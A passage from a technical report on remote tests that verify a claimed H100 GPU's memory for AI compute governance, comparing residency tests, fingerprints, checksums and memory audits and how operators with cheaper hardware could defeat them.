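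Monfared and colleagues recorded both the total time and the time the GPU spent on the calculation. A verifier who distrusts the responder can use only the total, because the responder's machine reports the GPU time.

They also ran the test while the same GPU was running language models of different sizes. The table compares this with another of their tests, a puzzle in which the GPU multiplies large matrices until a hash of the result falls below a target. One of their charts gives the GPU's memory as 96 GB, although the standard H100 has 80 GB.

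| Model running on the GPU | Model's memory | Model plus dataset | Where the dataset was | Mean time for the matrix puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 GB | HBM | 2.26 s |
| TinyLlama-1.1 | 2 GB | 62 GB | HBM | 3.00 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 GB | 69 GB | HBM | 3.80 s |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48 GB | 108 GB | partly in host memory | 4.69 s |

Only the largest model pushed part of the dataset out of HBM, and the response then took visibly longer. The memory test therefore detects a model only if it needs more memory than the dataset leaves free. The matrix puzzle slowed down even with the smallest model, because the puzzle and the model were competing for the same processor.

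An operator who wanted to hide the largest model would keep the dataset in HBM and move part of the model out of HBM instead. At least 12 GB of weights would then have to cross PCIe for every token, which takes 0.19 seconds, compared with 14 milliseconds to read all 48 GB from HBM. Monfared and colleagues see this slowdown as a built-in deterrent. The deterrent is weaker for an operator who serves many users at once, because the GPU can produce a token for each of them every time it reads the weights.

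### What a gap of 350 milliseconds implies

The reported gap is smaller than expected for a test that reads 60 GB. The data takes 0.94 seconds to arrive from host memory at PCIe 5.0's maximum speed of 64 GB/s. Real transfers are somewhat slower. *GPU Test Report* (2026), a benchmark log from a single server, reports 55.5 GB/s, which would raise the time to 1.08 seconds. Reading the same data from HBM takes 18 milliseconds, so the gap should be between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds.

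"More than 350 milliseconds" could be a cautious description of a larger gap. If the gap is close to 350 milliseconds, there are two likely explanations, and both would weaken the test.

The GPU may read only part of the dataset for each challenge. At the two PCIe speeds above, 20 to 23 GB can be transferred in a 350-millisecond gap, about a third of the dataset. Monfared and colleagues don't state how many bytes a challenge reads or how many Argon2id instances it runs. Their description of the masking step implies a scan of the whole dataset, but elsewhere they describe each challenge as one hash over "a fixed region" of memory. If that region were always the same 20 GB, the responder could keep it in HBM and move the other 40 GB out.

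If the challenge instead picked a different third each time, the delay would be proportional to the amount of data missing from the H100's memory. A deadline halfway between the hot and cold times would let the responder keep half the dataset (30 GB) in host memory. A deadline only 20 milliseconds above the honest time would reduce that to about 3.4 GB.

The other explanation is that hashing takes most of the time. A GPU can hash one piece of data while the next arrives, so the cold time depends on the slower of the two processes. If the full transfer takes 0.94 seconds and the gap is 0.35 seconds, the honest GPU needs 0.59 seconds, nearly all of it for hashing. In that time, 38 GB can arrive over PCIe. A responder could then keep more than 60% of the dataset in host memory and still answer as fast as an honest one.

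A rough count of operations makes this explanation plausible. If one call to BLAKE2b, the hash function used for the mask, covers 64 bytes, masking 60 GB takes about 2.4 trillion simple 32-bit operations. At roughly 15 trillion per second, an H100 would need about 0.16 seconds for the mask alone, nine times as long as it needs to read the data.

A verifier could tell which explanation is right by repeating the experiment with 0%, 10%, 20% and more of the dataset in host memory. If the response time rises from the first step, memory speed is the limit. If it stays flat at first, the flat part shows how much data a cheat can move to host memory unnoticed.

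### Responders the experiments left out

The experiments tested one H100 with the data in two different places. They did not include a responder using other hardware with enough fast memory of its own. A neighbouring GPU could supply the 60 GB over a 450 GB/s NVLink connection in 130 milliseconds. A card with 128 GB of GDDR7 could read the same data from its own memory in 30 milliseconds, only 12 milliseconds longer than the H100 needs. If hashing takes hundreds of milliseconds, the card's hashing speed would matter much more than that difference.

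The experiments also did not include a responder that deliberately stores only part of the dataset or recomputes it. Recomputing would be a risk only if the verifier sent a short seed instead of the random data.

Monfared and colleagues did not set a formal threshold for passing, and leave the rates of false alarms and missed cheats to future work. Even if a threshold had sorted all 550 measurements correctly, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.5% at 95% confidence. With one challenge a minute, that rate would mean about seven false alarms per GPU per day, so the verifier would have to wait for several late answers before accusing anyone.

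They do not claim that the tests withstand every attack, and they describe the measurements as "heuristic indicators of usage, not as proofs". A late answer therefore gives a verifier reason to look more closely, but an on-time answer could come from either an honest H100 or a substitute they did not test.

### A fingerprint for the GPU model

To make it harder to pass the challenge to a different kind of machine, Monfared and colleagues add a fingerprint based on rounding errors. Computers round the result of every floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the answer. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with 16-bit numbers:

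- (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1
- 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the format has no way to store −65,503 and rounds it back to −65,504.

Different GPUs add numbers in different orders and round at different points. Badash and colleagues found that the same short multiplication gives 0 on NVIDIA's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's cuBLAS library also chooses among many programs for multiplying matrices, depending on the chip and the matrices' shape. Results usually repeat exactly on one device but can differ between kinds of GPU. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the number of requests a GPU handles together can also change the order of the additions.

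The fingerprint uses these differences. The GPU runs a fixed series of neural-network layers on a fixed input, in several batch shapes that trigger different cuBLAS programs. It then hashes the rounding errors into a short key. The key determines the mask for the dataset, so a GPU that rounds differently gets the wrong key and returns the wrong digest.

The fingerprint identifies a model of GPU but doesn't distinguish individual H100s. Monfared and colleagues accept this because they aim only to rule out other kinds of hardware, and they say the fingerprint is "not a secure binding". It probably doesn't distinguish an H100 from an H200 either. This matters for a memory test because the two have the same processor design and differ mainly in their memory.

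A more serious weakness is that the program and the input never change, so every H100 with the same software should produce the same key. Someone could rent an H100 for a few minutes, copy the key and use it on any other hardware from then on. The verifier could prevent this by deriving the input from each challenge's nonces.

The responder would then need an H100 for every challenge, or a program that imitates one. Badash and colleagues have written such a program, which runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the matrix multiplications of three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, including the H100's. In their tests, every bit of its output was correct, even for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) also provides software models that work without the GPU.

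A tight deadline might still exclude this kind of imitation. Multiplying two matrices of that size takes 69 billion multiplications and about as many additions, which an H100 can do in about 0.14 milliseconds at its maximum speed. A processor core that imitated a billion multiplications per second would need more than a minute, and a hundred such cores would need 0.7 seconds. A different GPU could probably run the imitation much faster than those cores.

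The verifier can also use the same software to calculate the expected key without owning an H100. But the verifier must then specify which version of cuBLAS to use, because an update that selects a different program could make an honest prover's H100 fail.

### Argon2id as a continuous test

Monfared and colleagues also used Argon2id in a proof of work that keeps the GPU constantly busy. It works like cryptocurrency mining, and each attempt uses 1 MB of memory. They ran this test on a T4, an older NVIDIA GPU with 16 GB of graphics-card memory, so the results are not direct evidence about HBM.

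The solving times followed an exponential distribution, as expected for a search that depends on luck, and the average grew with the difficulty. The T4 took longer when it was also running TinyLlama, and longer still with the 9 GB version of Qwen2.5-7B.

As with Ethash, a verifier can learn little about the GPU's speed from a single solution, so Monfared and colleagues recommend collecting at least 20. If the verifier sets the limit so that 95% of honest GPUs pass with 20 solutions, a responder working at half the required speed would still pass about 7% of the time, and one at 90% of the required speed would pass almost nine times out of ten. As with separate scrypt instances, a responder can also divide the attempts among many small devices.

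### What the test costs an honest operator

In ten-minute runs with language models, the continuous tests used noticeably more power, and those based on proof of work and sequential calculations also slowed the models down. The memory test had a negligible effect on power and speed. It issued a challenge about once a minute, and each challenge took around a second or less, so the GPU spent at most about 2% of its time on the test.

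The test's main drawback is that its 60 GB dataset has to stay in memory the whole time, which leaves 20 GB of a standard H100 for other work. Qwen2.5-7B would fit in that space, but the 48 GB version of Qwen2.5-72B would not, even if the operator had declared it and was allowed to run it.

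## Checksums and memory filling on GPUs

In the tests described so far, the responder may run any program, as long as the answer is right and on time. *Software-based attestation* also checks the program. The verifier sends a routine that computes a checksum of its own code and some nearby memory, reading them in an unpredictable order. The verifier then times the response.

Malware that has changed one word of that code can keep the original word elsewhere and supply it whenever the checksum reads that address. Because the order of reads is unpredictable, the malware has to inspect every one, which adds at least one instruction per read. Over 100 million reads, on a processor that executes a billion instructions per second, this adds at least a tenth of a second. The delay is visible only if the routine has no idle time to hide the extra work and nobody can write a faster version of the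 routine.

Malware can also run an altered routine from another part of memory while computing the checksum over an intact copy. Preventing this requires a checksum that depends on the code that is running. One way to create this dependence is to use *self-modifying code*, which rewrites its own instructions according to the current checksum value.

### SAGE on the A100

Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues built what was, to their knowledge, the first such system for GPUs (*SAGE*, 2023). Their program runs 2,048 threads on each of the 108 multiprocessors of an NVIDIA A100, and these threads use every register. Any added code that needs a register must push data into slower memory, where an access takes 30 clock cycles instead of 4. A read from the GPU's main memory takes 250 to 500 cycles, and the threads fill that time with additions and shifts.

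The outside verifier first checks that an *enclave*, a protected area inside the server's Intel processor, is genuine. The enclave then sends the challenge to the GPU over PCIe and times the reply. SAGE therefore needs no secret key in the GPU, but the verifier must trust Intel's hardware.

| Version of the checksum | Time on the A100 | Share of peak speed | Time for the Intel server to compute the expected result |
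|---|---|---|---|
| No self-modifying code | 0.494 s | 99% | 102 s |
| Self-modifying code | 0.131 s | 75% | 47 s |
| Self-modifying code with an extra inner loop | 12.4 s | 100% | 39 min |

To measure the detection margin, Ivanov and colleagues ran the first version 100 times. It took 494.1 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9. They set the limit 2.5 standard deviations higher, at 496.4 milliseconds, which gives a false alarm about once in 200 runs. They then added one no-op to the loop of 428 instructions. The average rose to 497.7 milliseconds, and the fastest run took 496.6, just above the limit.

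This impressive result applies to the version without self-modifying code, which has no defence against the intact-copy trick. The second version has that defence but often waits for new instructions to load, which gives malware time to work unnoticed. The third does not give malware this time, but Ivanov and colleagues consider its checking time impractical. They think NVIDIA could solve the problem with an instruction that clears the instruction cache.

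Once the checksum had passed, SAGE added less than 5% to the running time of programs that took more than 14 milliseconds.

SAGE's main limitation as a memory test is that its checksum covers only 512 KiB, about 0.001% of the 40 GB on the tested A100. The A100's L2 cache is 80 times the size of this region and could hold all of it, although Cankaya, who lists SAGE among memory challenges, writes that the data must sit in HBM.

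*SAGE*, a preprint by Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), also assumes that its verifier knows the GPU's model, core count, memory layout and clock speed, and that only the software may be hostile. The verifier in this report wants to find out those hardware details. A chip that runs the checksum 1% faster saves 4.9 milliseconds, about twice the margin between the average run time and the time limit, so *SAGE* assumes that the checksum runs on the fastest GPU in the machine. If the machine has several GPUs, the verifier should start with the most powerful and keep each one under control while it tests the next.

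### Signed reports and latency maps

NVIDIA has since added attestation to its data-centre GPUs. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the GPU combines a secret fused into the chip with measurements of its firmware to produce a signing key. The GPU uses this key, which a chain of certificates links to NVIDIA, to sign a report about its firmware and driver. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote party checks this report together with one from the server's processor.

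A valid signature is more direct evidence of a genuine NVIDIA GPU than any checksum, if the verifier trusts NVIDIA and nobody has extracted a key. Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust NVIDIA. Ivanov and colleagues suggest using both a signature and a timed checksum, so that a cheater has to defeat both.

Researchers have also kept looking for tests that need no manufacturer's key. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* shifted the focus from code to where data is located. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, instead measured how long each multiprocessor takes to reach different parts of memory. On an H200, the timings divide the multiprocessors into two groups of 66, and reaching the other group's half of memory takes 31 extra cycles. A B200 has two groups of 74, one on each die, while the older V100 shows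 no split.

The maps stayed stable during six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, typically varying by 0.09 cycles. They also distinguished that card perfectly from an RTX PRO 6000, but these are different products, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can tell two H100s apart.

The method has two gaps as a remote memory test. The average latency was about 350 cycles with either 80 or 90 GiB in use, so the map does not measure capacity. The GPU also does its own timing and the verifier checks only a summary, so a responder that controls its machine could copy the map of a real H200 and return it from any computer. Alpay and Alpay limit their conclusion to cooperative hosts.

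### MULTIPASS: a polynomial over memory

Ivanov and colleagues could not prove that their checksum has no faster version. In 2019, Gligor and Woo proved that no faster version exists for a family of polynomials on an idealised computer. Doku and Dinda turned this theory into a working test, MULTIPASS, in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025).

The memory contents are a list of numbers *v*₀ to *v_d*. The verifier sends *k* random numbers *r*₀ to *r*₍*k*−1₎ and another random number *x*. With all arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, the device computes

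H = Σ (*vᵢ* XOR *sᵢ*) · *xⁱ*, where *sᵢ* = *r*₀ + *r*₁(*i* + 1) + … + *r*₍*k*−1₎(*i* + 1)^(*k*−1).

In a small example, the memory holds 5, 3 and 7, the prime is 101, *x* is 10, and the random numbers are 2 and 4. The masks *sᵢ* are then 6, 10 and 14, and XOR turns the memory words into 3, 9 and 9. The device works from the last word to the first, multiplying by *x* and adding the next word each time:

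- 9 · 10 + 9 = 99
- 99 · 10 + 3 = 993, which leaves 84 when divided by 101.

This method is called Horner's rule. On the idealised computer, any program that returns the correct value needs at least

*k* + 22 words of memory and (6*k* − 4) · 6*d* clock cycles,

except with probability at most 3/*p*. With *k* = 8, that is 30 words and 264 cycles per memory word. A program that also carries malware needs more space, but the contents under test already fill the fast memory. It has to move something to slower memory and bring it back on every pass. For *P* passes, *S* bytes of extra data and a slow memory with bandwidth *B*, the delay is at least *P* · *S*/*B*.

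The memory bound does not grow with *d*, so it applies only to the space needed for the calculation, not to the contents of memory. Doku and Dinda therefore recommend filling unused memory with random values, which a cheater cannot compress.

The MULTIPASS test ran on a RockPro64, a small computer with an ARM processor, while a separate microcontroller timed it over a serial cable. Five hundred passes over 192 KB of on-chip memory took 9.59 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.185 milliseconds. Swapping one word to DRAM on each pass added about 4 milliseconds. Hiding the word in the memory addresses reserved for input and output devices, which is faster, added about 1 millisecond. Two of the three statistical rules classified all the runs correctly.

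They have not tried it on a GPU. A single pass over the board's 4 GB of DRAM took 28 minutes on one core, and at that rate 80 GB would take about nine hours.

Doku and Dinda's published algorithm for MULTIPASS takes its addresses from a shuffle that depends only on the verifier's seed, so a program can work them out in advance. This contradicts their claim that parallel hardware cannot speed up MULTIPASS because each result determines the next address. The polynomial is also a sum, so several processors can each compute part of it. In the example above, one processor can compute 99 from the last two words while another computes 3 from the first word, and combining them takes one multiplication and one addition. An H100 could therefore run MULTIPASS on thousands of threads, but a cheat could also gain time by using extra processors.

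### Memory exhaustion protocols

*Memory exhaustion protocols*, a rough sketch from December 2025, describes how an inspector could check that a GPU is doing nothing if governments agreed to pause AI development. In the simplest version, the inspector fills 99% of the GPU's memory with random data and asks for the data back at the end. At the sketch's assumed speed of 100 MB/s for the inspector's connection, sending 80 GB takes 13 minutes in each direction.

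Between those two moments, the GPU could also use the full memory as scratch space, as long as it restores the contents afterwards. Computer scientists call this *catalytic computation*. The designers expect it to have little practical use, but their argument relies on unproven assumptions.

A timed version needs much less communication:

1. The verifier sends a short seed. The responder uses a deliberately slow function to expand it into a string that fills 99% of the memory.
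2. The verifier sends a new seed. The responder expands this one with a fast hash into a mask as long as the stored string.
3. The responder returns the *dot product* of the mask and the string, which is 1 if an odd number of positions hold a 1 in both and 0 otherwise. For the string 1011 and the mask 0110, only the third position counts, so the answer is 1.
4. The verifier rejects wrong answers and any that take more than twice the honest time. It sends the next seed as soon as the previous audit ends.

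A responder with missing data has a one-in-two chance of guessing a one-bit answer correctly, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing 20 in a row. The verifier can check the answers later or ask for a short proof that they are correct.

The limit is twice the honest time, so a responder that answers at full speed is free for half of every interval, even though the close spacing should leave it no time for other work. A dot product also needs little arithmetic, so most of the GPU's matrix hardware stays idle even during the audit. Still, with less than 1 GB of memory free, the responder could not run a large model entirely on the GPU.

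The designers warn that the sketch probably contains major errors, and they have not checked whether it works with the specifications of an H100. They think the link to the disk is slow enough to prevent a responder from keeping data there. They are much less confident about the server's main processor, which could compute part of the dot product. They propose replacing the dot product with matrix multiplication, at which GPUs are far better, but leave the details open.

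### One audit of an H100

The audit as sketched makes its mask with SHA-256, which needs at least a thousand simple operations for every 32 bytes of output. At roughly 15 trillion operations per second, an H100 would take at least 0.17 seconds to make an 80 GB mask, while reading its 80 GB of memory takes about 26 milliseconds. Instead of 52 milliseconds, the limit of twice the honest time would therefore be at least 0.33 seconds, which is long enough to fetch 21 GB over PCIe.

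The verifier therefore needs a mask that takes less computation. The H100 can perform about 18 simple operations for every four bytes in the time it takes to read the memory, so the mask and the sum together must use no more than that.

Now suppose that a tenth of the string, 8 GB, is missing from HBM. Regenerating it takes a tenth as long as the original filling on the same chip:

regeneration time = missing share × filling time.

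With one SHA-256 hash for every 32 bytes, filling takes 0.17 seconds and regenerating the missing part takes 17 milliseconds, well within the limit. With a hundred hashes in a row for every 32 bytes, filling takes 17 seconds and regenerating the missing part takes 1.7 seconds, more than thirty times the limit. About 33 H100s working together could still regenerate it in time, because the pieces are independent, but the verifier can raise the number of hashes further, which makes filling take longer.

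Regeneration is not the responder's only option:

| Source of the missing 8 GB | Time | Within 52 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerated on the H100, 100 hashes per 32 bytes | 1.7 s | no |
| Copied from host memory over PCIe 5.0 | 125 ms | no |
| Copied from another GPU over NVLink at 450 GB/s | 18 ms | yes |
| Summed by a server processor that reads at 1.2 TB/s | 7 ms | yes |

The last row confirms the designers' worry. The server processor computes the dot product for its own 8 GB and sends a single bit instead of sending the data to the GPU, so the slow PCIe link no longer matters. If arithmetic does not slow it down, such a processor could cover more than 60 GB within the time limit, leaving less than 20 GB for the H100. Even with a limit of 26 milliseconds and no allowance for delays, it could cover 31 GB.

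Matrix multiplication would make this much harder. The verifier could treat the 80 GB as 40 billion two-byte numbers in a square table with 200,000 rows, and ask the responder to multiply it by a random table with 256 columns. This takes about 20 trillion multiplications and additions. An H100 at maximum speed needs 21 milliseconds to do them, slightly less than it needs to read the data, so both its memory and its matrix hardware would be busy. If we assume a server processor can do 10 trillion such operations per second, it would take 0.2 seconds to do the part of the work that covers 8 GB.

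The random table would also be only about 100 MB, so generating it with SHA-256 would take a fraction of a millisecond. The verifier would have to use whole numbers or specify the order of the additions, because GPUs round differently.

But matrix multiplication does not stop the responder from using other accelerators, because its result is also made up of sums. Two 40 GB cards that each read at 2 TB/s could still beat the H100, since they would only have to combine short results at the end, whereas Argon2 would make them exchange data throughout. A sum over the whole memory is a good test of total bandwidth, but that bandwidth can come from any number of devices.

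The verifier could make sharing slower by dividing the audit into short rounds, with each round's mask depending on the previous round's total. An H100 reads about 3.35 MB in a microsecond, so rounds of that size would require about 24,000 exchanges between the devices. If each exchange took another microsecond, as between neighbouring servers, the audit would take at least twice as long. An honest H100 would also have to combine the results of all its multiprocessors in every round, and nobody has measured how much this would slow it down.

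## The tests compared against cheaper hardware

The table below lists the tests by what a responder must have to pass them. Figures are for a claimed H100 with 80 GB unless the entry lists other hardware. Downtime excludes the 1.25 seconds it takes to move a model out of memory over PCIe and the 1.25 seconds it takes to move it back. The table omits the latency maps of cloud GPUs because the responder takes those timings itself.

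| Test | What it forces | Best known way to use less memory | Cost to the verifier | Honest operator's downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scrypt, one instance | sequential time, latency | keep every second block, hash 25% more | repeat the run, about 5 min | about 5 min |
| Argon2d, many lanes, two passes | bandwidth, over half the capacity | keep half the blocks, at least 1.5 times the time | repeat the run, about 30 s | 0.12 s or more |
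| MTP | 2 GiB of capacity | false blocks, up to 4 times cheaper in area × time | check a 187 KiB proof | about 0.7 s on a PC |
| Ethash, 80 GB dataset | bandwidth, capacity | recompute from a 1.25 GB table in on-chip SRAM | 40 s once, then 3 ms per solution | about 16 s |
| Equihash, Cuckoo Cycle | some memory, depending on the solver | a slower solver | recompute a few hashes | varies with luck |
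| PoSME | latency, sequential time | replay the history of missing blocks | check a sample of steps | 14 min for 10 million steps |
| Chia, new format | capacity of any kind | drop bits (saves 2.5%) or rebuild a plot in 2 s | very small | about 2.5 min |
| Filecoin | capacity, slow regeneration | omit up to 20%, which the proof does not cover | 150 KB of openings per replica | seconds, after hours of sealing on a server |
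| Secure erasure from a seed | capacity within reach of 1 ms | hash 60% faster than the tested processor | 13 core-minutes for 900 labels | about 43 min for a GB200 tray |
| Secure erasure with random data | capacity within reach of 1 ms | none that saves much | send 80 GB, 1.6 s at 400 Gb/s | about 2 s |
| H100 residency test | bandwidth to 60 GB | possibly half the data in host memory | repeat the run with a copy of the data | up to 2% of the time, with 60 GB always occupied |
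| SAGE, long version | intact code, sequential speed | unnecessary, since 512 KiB fits in cache | 39 min | 12 s |
| MULTIPASS | a read of every word | split the sum among processors | repeat the sum | unmeasured on GPUs |
| Memory exhaustion audit | total bandwidth | let the server's processor sum a part | repeat the sum | all of the time |

Most of these tests measure a resource that a cheap server also has. Only the many-lane Argon2d, Ethash, the residency test and the exhaustion audit make much use of bandwidth, where an H100 has a clear advantage.

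### Five substitutes and what they cost

Kryptex's *NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3*, a page on a cryptocurrency mining site, listed the H100 at $20,000 in January 2026. The natural older substitute is the A100, which also comes in an 80 GB version, but its price is much less certain. In April 2026, Kryptex's *NVIDIA A100* listed it at $4,500, while *NVIDIA A100 GPU*, updated a day later on the same site, listed it at $10,000. Neither price is clearly for the 80 GB version.

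The RTX 5090 graphics card has 32 GB of memory and reads at about 1.8 TB/s, according to *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, and Chia Network priced it at $3,700. GPU-Monkey's *KFA2 GeForce RTX 4090 HOF in Crypto-Mining Ethereum Hashrate (MH/s)* lists the older RTX 4090 at 24 GB and 1,008 GB/s. Three RTX 5090s or four RTX 4090s together therefore exceed one H100 in both capacity and bandwidth.

| Hardware | Memory | Total bandwidth | Price |
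|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB HBM3 | 3.35 TB/s | $20,000 |
| Server with one Xeon 8360Y | terabytes of DDR4 | 0.2 TB/s | – |
| Server with one Vera | 1.5 TB of DRAM | 1.2 TB/s | – |
| Three RTX 5090s | 96 GB GDDR7 | 5.4 TB/s | $11,100 |
| Four RTX 4090s | 96 GB GDDR6X | 4.0 TB/s | – |
| A100 | 80 GB HBM2e | 2.04 TB/s | $4,500 to $10,000 |
| 160 Groq 3 chips | 80 GB SRAM | over 12,000 TB/s | – |
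| Accelerator that stores half | 40 GB HBM | 3.35 TB/s | – |

A dash marks hardware without a dependable price, and the card prices exclude the host computer. Server DRAM is cheaper per gigabyte than HBM. Patel and colleagues report that SK Hynix's DDR4 stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.16 for its HBM3. At those densities, 80 GB takes about 2,200 mm² of silicon as DDR4 and 4,000 mm² as HBM3. Stacking the HBM3 dies adds to the cost.

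The next table assumes that the verifier allows 1.25 times as long as the H100 takes. "Blocks on demand" covers Chia, Filecoin and secure erasure, which have their own deadlines.

| Substitute | scrypt, one instance | Blocks on demand | Ethash, 80 GB | Argon2d, two passes | Sum over all memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server DRAM | passes | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Three RTX 5090s | probably passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
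| One A100 | probably passes | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Two A100s | probably passes | passes | passes | probably passes | passes |
| 160 Groq 3 chips | probably passes | passes | passes with six | probably passes | passes |
| Accelerator that stores half | just passes | only Chia, if the deadline is slow | fails | fails | fails |

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* rates the difficulty of outsourcing the residency test as "High", but whether three graphics cards could pass it depends on their hashing speed and on the GPU fingerprint.

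### What small random reads cost

A stronger test could combine Argon2d's slow fill with Ethash's random reads. The reads should be small, because large blocks make it easier to divide the work among cards. But very small reads waste most of the bandwidth.

NVIDIA's *Maximizing Performance with Massively Parallel Hash Maps on GPUs* gives measurements for random reads of 8 bytes:

| Chip | Peak bandwidth | Random 8-byte reads | Reads per second |
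|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3,352 GB/s | 256 GB/s | 32 billion |
| A100, 80 GB | 2,039 GB/s | 141 GB/s | 18 billion |
| Xeon 8360Y, DDR4 | 204 GB/s | 15 GB/s | 1.9 billion |

The H100 delivers only 8% of its peak this way. Part of the reason is that NVIDIA's GPUs cannot fetch less than 32 bytes at a time from the L2 cache (Jünger, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025, *Optimizing Bloom Filters on Modern GPUs*). The H100 therefore moves at least 1 TB/s to deliver 256 GB/s of useful data.

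That still leaves two thirds of the bandwidth unused. Finn's *What happens when a GPU reads memory* traces a read through an RTX 4090 and describes another delay. The memory chip first has to open a row of cells, which is slow, and can then read several pieces of that row quickly. A 128-byte line needs one opened row and four quick reads, so it gets more data from each opening than an 8-byte read does.

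If the H100 can make 32 billion random reads per second whatever their size, blocks must be at least 3,352 GB/s ÷ 32 billion reads/s = about 105 bytes long to use the full bandwidth. A block of 128 bytes would then be close to the minimum.

Ethereum mining supports this estimate, because Ethash also reads 128 bytes at a time. The CMP 170HX, a mining card that NVIDIA probably made from defective A100 chips, had 8 GB of HBM2e and 1,493 GB/s of bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's CMP170HX in the Wild With 164 MHps of Ethereum Mining Performance* reports a hash rate of 164 MH/s. Each hash reads 8 KiB, so the card read 1,343 GB/s, or 90% of its peak. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* measured about the same share, 90 to 92%, for streaming reads on the RTX 4090, the A100 and the H800.

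However, the mining dataset was only about 5 GB. Reads scattered over a whole 80 GB memory may be slower, because the chip caches only a limited number of recent address translations. *Enabling full-speed random access to the entire memory on the A100 GPU* (2024) found that the A100 reaches full speed across its entire memory only if each thread stays within a window of less than 64 GB. The H100 may or may not have the same limit.

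If the windows don't overlap, so that half of the threads read only the first 40 GB and the others only the second 40 GB, two 40 GB cards can share the work without exchanging data. Overlapping windows prevent this. For example, if one group of threads reads from 0 to 60 GB and another from 20 to 80 GB, no division into four equal parts separates the two groups.

### Building the combined test

The test could run as follows:

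1. The verifier sends each accelerator its own seed. The responder fills almost all of its memory with two passes of Argon2d, using thousands of lanes.
2. The verifier sends a fresh challenge and starts its clock. The responder starts several thousand chains, each with a 64-byte state derived from the challenge.
3. In every step, a chain's state determines the position of a 128-byte block. The responder reads that block and mixes it into the state, which gives the next position.
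4. After a fixed number of steps, the responder returns one hash of all the final states. It sends the states themselves after the deadline.

The H100 needs about 9,200 chains to keep its HBM busy. Together, they read 80 GB in 68,000 steps per chain. A hundred such passes take 2.6 seconds at 91% of the specified bandwidth.

The mixing must take few operations. An H100 can perform about 576 simple operations in the time it takes to read 128 bytes. Salsa20/8, the small hash inside scrypt, needs about 400 for a 64-byte state. The responder could add the first half of the block, run half of the rounds, add the second half and run the rest. That would leave about a quarter of the operations for everything else. If the program just XORed the two halves of the block together, a responder could store only the 64-byte result and save half of its memory.

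The difference in block sizes between filling and reading penalises missing data. Argon2d works in blocks of 1 KiB, so a responder that lacks a 128-byte piece has to read at least two whole parent blocks, 16 times as much data. If half of the data is missing, the average read grows to at least

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 16 = 8.5

times its normal size. Extra processors don't help with this. Biryukov and Khovratovich point out that once recomputation fills the available bandwidth, the running time grows with the total work. A responder with a quarter of the blocks therefore pays for about 20 recomputed blocks per lookup, although the longest sequence among them is only 5.5.

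Fetching missing data from host memory is a better way to cheat. As with Ethash, an H100 could keep about 2% of the data in host memory and fetch it over PCIe without losing time. Faster links raise this share. Graddon and colleagues measured 345 GB/s from host memory and 3,165 GB/s from HBM on NVIDIA's GH200, so a responder with that machine could keep about 10% of the data outside HBM.

The verifier can check a random sample of the chains instead of repeating them all. A lone A100 given 10% more than the honest time finishes about two thirds of the chains and must make up the other final states. If the verifier recomputes 20 chains chosen at random, the A100 goes undetected with a probability of about one in 3,000. The fill still takes most of the verifier's time, at about 30 seconds per challenge. The operator needs a little over five seconds to move a model out, fill the memory, answer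 and move the model back, so an hourly test would use 0.15% of the accelerator's time. Cankaya wants verification to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

### Dividing the memory among four cards

Four cards could each hold 20 GB of the data. When a chain's next block is on another card, the responder doesn't have to fetch the block. It can send the chain's 64-byte state to that card and continue there. With *n* cards, a random next block is on a different card with probability 1 − 1/*n*, so

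traffic between cards = bandwidth × (1 − 1/*n*) × state size ÷ block size.

To match an H100, four cards must together make 26 billion reads per second with 128-byte blocks. Three quarters of the steps cross to another card, creating a total of about 1.3 TB/s of traffic between cards.

| Block size | Total traffic | Sent by each card | Time over PCIe 5.0 (H100 = 1) | Fits NVLink at 450 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
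| 128 bytes | 1,256 GB/s | 314 GB/s | 4.9 | yes |
| 256 bytes | 628 GB/s | 157 GB/s | 2.5 | yes |
| 512 bytes | 314 GB/s | 79 GB/s | 1.2 | yes |
| 1 KiB | 157 GB/s | 39 GB/s | 1 | yes |
| 4 KiB | 39 GB/s | 10 GB/s | 1 | yes |

The table counts only the volume of traffic. Small blocks stop cards that communicate over PCIe, including the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. With 4 KiB blocks, these cards would have bandwidth to spare. Ten CMP 170HX cards have a total of 80 GB of memory and almost 15 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so they would do very well on a sum over memory. But in the combined test each card would have to send 151 GB/s, and Tom's Hardware puts its PCIe link at only 250 MB/s.

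NVLink can carry the traffic even for 128-byte blocks. A larger state would help a little, because with a 128-byte state each card would have to send 628 GB/s, more than NVLink's 450 GB/s. A state larger than that would add nothing, because the responder would fetch the 128-byte block instead of moving the state.

The verifier can also slow down a group of cards by limiting the number of chains, because each chain has to wait for every transfer. If a transfer takes 1 microsecond, the average step takes about 1.1 microseconds instead of 0.35, and four cards need three times as long as the H100, whatever the bandwidth of their links. At half a microsecond per transfer, they still need twice as long. This works only if the verifier allows no more chains than an honest H100 needs. With three times as many, the cards could work on other chains during the transfers and lose almost no time. An honest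 chip needs some extra chains because reads take longer when thousands of them compete, so the usable margin is probably well below three.

### A second copy instead of a smaller share

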